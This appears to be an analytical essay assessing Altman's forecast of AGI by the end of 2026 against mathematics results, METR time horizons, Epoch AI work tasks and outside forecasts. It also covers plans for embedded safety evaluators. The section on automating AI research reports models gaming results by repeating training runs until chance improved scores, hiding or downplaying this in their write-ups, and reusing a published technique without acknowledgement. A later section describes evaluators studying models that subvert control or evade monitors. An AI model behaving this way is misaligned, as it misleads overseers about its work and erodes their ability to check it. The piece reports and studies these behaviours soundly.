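Altman has also sometimes spoken as if his threshold for AGI had risen. In December 2025 he suggested that AGI might already have "whooshed by", but he later predicted it for 2026. His use of "the singularity" is also inconsistent. In July he said it had arrived, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, and in December he said humanity was on the eve of it. He seems to use these words partly to convey how impressed he is, so different wording does not always mean that he has changed his view.

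The lower threshold for AGI explains some of the two-year shift, but how much depends on what Altman meant by the term in January 2025. If he meant a system that could do a researcher's job, the closest current equivalent is OpenAI's automated researcher, due by March 2028. His date for that kind of AGI would have moved 295 days earlier, from 20 January 2029 to the end of March 2028. The other 456 days, about three-fifths of the shift, would come from applying the term to a less capable system.

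Altman probably already had a modest system in mind in January 2025. A month earlier he had said that AGI would matter much less than people thought, and a month later he defined it as human-level ability in many fields. He therefore seems to have lowered his threshold mostly before he gave the presidential term as a date. The lower threshold helps explain why he expected AGI in the 2020s at all, but it probably explains little or none of the shift from 2029 to 2026.

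The later change probably has more to do with what he could see. In January 2025 he was predicting models that OpenAI had not yet built, and much could go wrong in four years. By August 2026 he had used Astra, and OpenAI was about to resume its largest training run. He now had to guess only how good the next model or two would be and whether he would be willing to call one of them AGI, rather than how the technology would develop over a presidential term.

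## Capability tests and outside forecasts as checks on the year-end claim

Nobody outside OpenAI can yet test the system Altman predicted, but OpenAI has published work by its unreleased models, and outside groups have tested its released ones. By early December 2026, AI was extremely good at mathematics but still unreliable at work that requires judgment. The forecast therefore looks right under some definitions of AGI and premature under others.

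### Mathematics by unreleased models

The best public evidence of what OpenAI's internal systems can do is mathematical. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them. That rate would be low for routine work such as bookkeeping, but mathematicians can spend years on one open problem without making progress.

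OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These corrections affected 2.4 per cent of the manuscripts, and OpenAI made more later in the month. OpenAI also supplied formal versions of many proofs, which a computer can check step by step.

An internal OpenAI model then disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December, as GeekRadar describes in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The conjecture was that any space that matches the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean, a proof-checking language.

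These results support one part of Altman's threshold. He told customers before Astra's launch that inventing things "in a way that matters" was AGI-like, and a model that settles a major question in topology has surely done so.

However, mathematics suits AI unusually well. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields, so companies can train models on huge numbers of graded attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have accelerated as much in other fields. A biologist may wait years to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice, so companies can't quickly grade thousands of such choices to train a model.

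### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. Length is the time a skilled person needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months.

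METR's threshold for AGI includes complex projects that last for months. One month of full-time work is about 170 hours, and at the current pace public models would reach a time horizon of that length in September 2027. OpenAI's internal models may be ahead, but a model four months ahead of the public ones would have had a horizon of only about 58 hours in November.

The trend is more reliable than the exact numbers. METR usually takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty included. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same factor applied to the new tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere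 from 12 to 62 hours.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two more tasks that METR gave models, both of which depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks resemble the work of a senior researcher, who decides what is worth measuring and which arguments are good.

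Astra's benchmark scores are mostly very high, but two of the most impressive need qualifying. One is its score of 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, as reported by Huxiu. OpenAI funded the development of this mathematics benchmark and has exclusive access to some of its problems.

Astra also scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the rules of unfamiliar two-dimensional games. This comes closer to testing general intelligence than an exam does, because the model cannot rely on having seen the game. But OpenAI got that score with its own setup, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves and summarised old material instead of cutting it off. With the standard setup, which is the same for every company, Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent.

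Both scores are valid. The lower one allows a fair comparison between companies, and the higher one shows what Astra can do with a better memory. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly at an unfamiliar game. The higher score is more relevant to Altman's claim because he predicted a system, which can include whatever memory OpenAI builds around the model.

Astra's lead was also narrow and uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. If OpenAI's next model is AGI because it is somewhat better than Astra, Anthropic's next model may well be AGI too.

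### Tests on real work

Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, but most paid work is not easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that Epoch AI's staff regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch AI holds them to the standard it expects of people. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent.

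*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. None met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two were roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

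A model can have a high average score without completing any task fully. If a report has to meet ten requirements and a model has an independent 82 per cent chance of meeting each one, the model will meet all ten only 14 per cent of the time. If the chance is 65 per cent, it will meet all ten about once in 75 attempts. An employer who has to find and fix the failures may save less time than the average suggests.

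Epoch AI is a small organization that does demanding work, so its employee standard may be well above a typical office's. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, and contractors do economically valuable work. The result therefore doesn't show that AI is worse than most workers at most tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the public models already outperform people at most paid work.

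GDPx, a test from the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, covers more fields but is less suited to judging whether a system meets the Charter's definition. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on the test's 206 tasks, although they found it poor at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best AI to matter most, such as chip design, finance and law, and left out others, such as government and real estate. That choice is sensible for investors who follow the leading models, but a system could win on every GDPx task and still be worse than people at most of the work in the economy.

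OpenAI's own researchers provide evidence on a larger scale. The Rundown AI reported that in October their agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours. These rates had risen from 23 and 13 per cent in March, though this may partly be because researchers became better at choosing what to delegate.

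AI agents' performance varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have traded 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months with the best agents. That is a very high value to place on software, but the typical respondent would still have kept most of their team.

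Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He looks at the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time, because people need reliable help. An extrapolation from benchmarks put this at 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September, which was 133 times his central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's agents. When he compared the same models, the gap fell to a factor of 33.

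Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. If one in five delegated tasks is impossible, even a perfect agent will succeed only 80 per cent of the time. An agent can also fail an easy task because a researcher explained it badly. The true gap is probably smaller than a factor of 33, but OpenAI's figures show a large gap even without Naam's calculation. Its agents succeeded less than half the time on two-to-four-hour tasks in October, while METR found a 50 per cent success rate on tasks of up to 27 hours in November.

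### Whether AI can do original research alone

OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". When OpenAI sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited them to people, but they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that AI now proposes and tests its own ideas in some projects, while people still set the priorities.

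In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested what models can do without that help. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 hours of GPU time. They compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that technique or had internet access.

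On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's improvement, but this fell to 15 per cent after Owen and Bye accounted for its method slowing down training. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their own notes indicated that this would inflate the results. GPT-5.6 Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

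Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the published technique, which it did not acknowledge. These models therefore had difficulty carrying out an idea well even when they did not have to think of it themselves.

The comparison is somewhat harsh because Owen and Bye chose a published success, and most people with 3,000 GPU hours would also fail to invent something as good. It also covers only one task, and Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than those of a year ago. But a human researcher who repeated an experiment until it looked good and hid this would cause serious problems for colleagues. A system that does so needs somebody to check all its work, which counts against calling it highly autonomous.

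### Continual learning and physical work

The two gaps Altman listed in July were continual learning and complex physical tasks. OpenAI has worked around the continual learning gap more than it has closed it. In Codex, Astra can keep notes when its working memory fills up and search earlier messages and results, according to Huxiu. It also finds details in very long texts more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test that hides eight similar items in up to a million tokens of text, Astra's accuracy at the longest lengths was 96.3 per cent, compared with 73.8 per cent for Sol.

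This improves what Astra can remember, which is only part of learning. A new accountant can find out what her colleagues did by reading all their notes from previous years, but after a year of practice she also works faster and notices mistakes that the notes don't mention. Better notes would satisfy Brockman, but not someone who requires the model itself to improve with experience.

The tests above all take place on a computer, so they provide less evidence about physical work. Astra scored 95.9 per cent on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design, but a model that can design an object cannot necessarily build it. If the Charter's "economically valuable work" includes physical jobs, its threshold is much harder to reach. For example, if physical jobs made up 40 per cent of paid work and AI did none of them better than people, it would have to outperform people at more than five-sixths of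 the remaining work to cover more than half of the total.

### How the verdict changes with the definition

Researchers who have thought about AGI for decades disagree about whether it has arrived. Musser interviewed several of them for the Scientific American article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, two weeks after the Astra launch. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, believes that "we got AGI when we started to have language". Predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a model trained to do it can attempt an open-ended range of tasks. On this view, even early language models were general, though not very capable.

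Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, disagrees because today's models need so much data and computing power. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn and reason better after reading far less. People learn to do jobs without reading the whole internet, so few would fail this test of efficiency. But the test measures how a system becomes capable, which may not matter to someone who wants to know whether AI will replace accountants.

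Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the idea of AGI, has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself. He also finds that it lacks a creative spark. After he spoke, OpenAI published its October mathematics, which gives good reason to doubt that the company's internal models lack that spark. Other experienced users are closer to Altman's view. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

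*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, offers a way to measure this unevenness. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores models on ten equally weighted areas of intelligence, such as mathematics, reasoning and visual processing. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both got zero for storing new long-term memories.

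Models have improved greatly since then, so Astra would presumably score higher than GPT-5. But a model with full marks in the other nine areas and zero for storing memories would reach only 90 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues say very long working memory and document search compensate for this weakness, so better notes would not remove it. By their definition, AGI requires something close to the continual learning that Altman found missing in July.

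| Definition | What it requires | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas | Open-ended ability, gained through language | Met years ago |
| Bach | Better learning and reasoning from far less data | Not met |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The full range of a well-educated adult's abilities | Probably not met, because of memory |
| OpenAI's Charter | High autonomy and better work than people at most paid tasks | Not met by any public model that outsiders have tested |
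| Altman's own label | A system he would call AGI | Important inventions achieved; his other requirements unknown |

Altman's own definition of AGI is the easiest of the unmet ones to satisfy by 31 December, because he can decide that important inventions are enough. The Charter's definition is much harder to meet, because OpenAI's internal system would have to go from well below Epoch AI's employee standard to better than people at most jobs in less than one model generation after GPT-6.2 Astra. Evidence of great ability in mathematics makes that only slightly more likely.

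### What outside forecasters expect

The outside forecasts range from one year away to more than two decades away. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large surveys of forecasters, polled a panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

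The word "every" explains some of the gap between the panel's date and Altman's. Suppose there are 100 such occupations and AI leads in 95 of them by 2030. If it then takes the lead in one more every four years, it will not lead in all 100 until 2050. The Charter requires only "most", so in this example AI would meet its threshold by 2030, leaving physical work aside. The panel also answered before Astra and the October mathematics, and Todd found that superforecasters have tended to underestimate AI.

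Other forecasters expect much greater progress much sooner. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a naive extrapolation from this leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

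Forecast timelines can become very short if each advance in AI speeds up the next. If AI makes research twice as fast, researchers make a normal year's progress in six months. If that progress doubles their speed again, the next year's worth takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and any number of further steps fits within the same twelve months. But if each step makes research only 20 per cent faster, the same series takes five years, and if the speedups stop, the total time has no limit. Two careful people can therefore agree on how fast research is now but disagree by decades on the timeline.

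Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's assessment still persuaded many people to shorten their timelines. RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI without human help. Naam's figures from inside OpenAI and Google are a good reason to make a more cautious forecast than the extrapolation. METR measured progress on clearly defined tasks, but deciding which tasks to define may be the slower part of research.

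Altman's dates changed in line with those of other laboratories but not with the larger surveys. His main rival, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, was already predicting in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2026, the year Altman named 19 months later. The panel's medians, by contrast, are close to the 2047 date that AI researchers gave in 2023 for machines that outperform people at every task, although the questions and respondents differed. People in the laboratories see new models early and gain from optimism, and either could explain why their dates agree.

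Anthropic has since made a claim that outsiders can compare with Altman's. Cotra reports that in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It had already defined the threshold in its safety policy as progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause.

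Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, and METR's estimate of 1.9 is close enough to two for people to argue about it. Readers can't check Altman's forecast the same way because he never wrote down what he would count as AGI. They know what would make Anthropic's claim false, although it is narrower than Altman's and companies have legal reasons to warn investors about too much rather than too little.

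### Who could check an internal system

On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, which would have let them see an internal system before its release. On 16 November the company announced its first four assessors, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their task is to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, not whether a model is AGI.

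Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people who use them, has the broader of the two assignments with known details. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke this, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it. The team may also explain publicly what limits it worked under.

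Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a smaller project. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to achieve. If both projects began when the groups announced them, Transluce would finish around Christmas and Apollo Research in mid-March 2027, so Apollo's staff would still be at OpenAI when Altman's forecast comes due at year-end.

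Outside assessors might see the system Altman meant and still be unable to settle whether his claim was true. For example, Apollo Research could report that a new model had tried to evade its monitors, which would tell readers that the model existed but not whether it could do an accountant's job. OpenAI can also redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication, so even news of the model could come months later.

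NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the access is more limited than Altman's pledge suggested. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily. But he concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's commitment, and he hopes the company will use the pilot as a step towards fulfilling it.

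Testing a model only at release would be too late to check the year-end claim, because an outside tester could not tell whether OpenAI had the model by 31 December or finished it in February. Apollo Research made a similar point about safety in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers often saw only the final version, shortly before the public did, and could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

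METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can investigate a company's internal progress but may be able to share little of the evidence. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. OpenAI would have the same reason to hide details of its best unreleased model, so the public might get an outside evaluator's conclusion without the evidence needed to check it.

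OpenAI could let Epoch AI give the internal system the same work tasks it gave the six public models and publish only the grades, without revealing how the system works. If the system met the employee standard on most of the tasks, that would be much better evidence for the Charter's kind of AGI than another mathematical result. The test would take a few graders and some computing time, and Altman could ask for it before deciding whether to call the system AGI.
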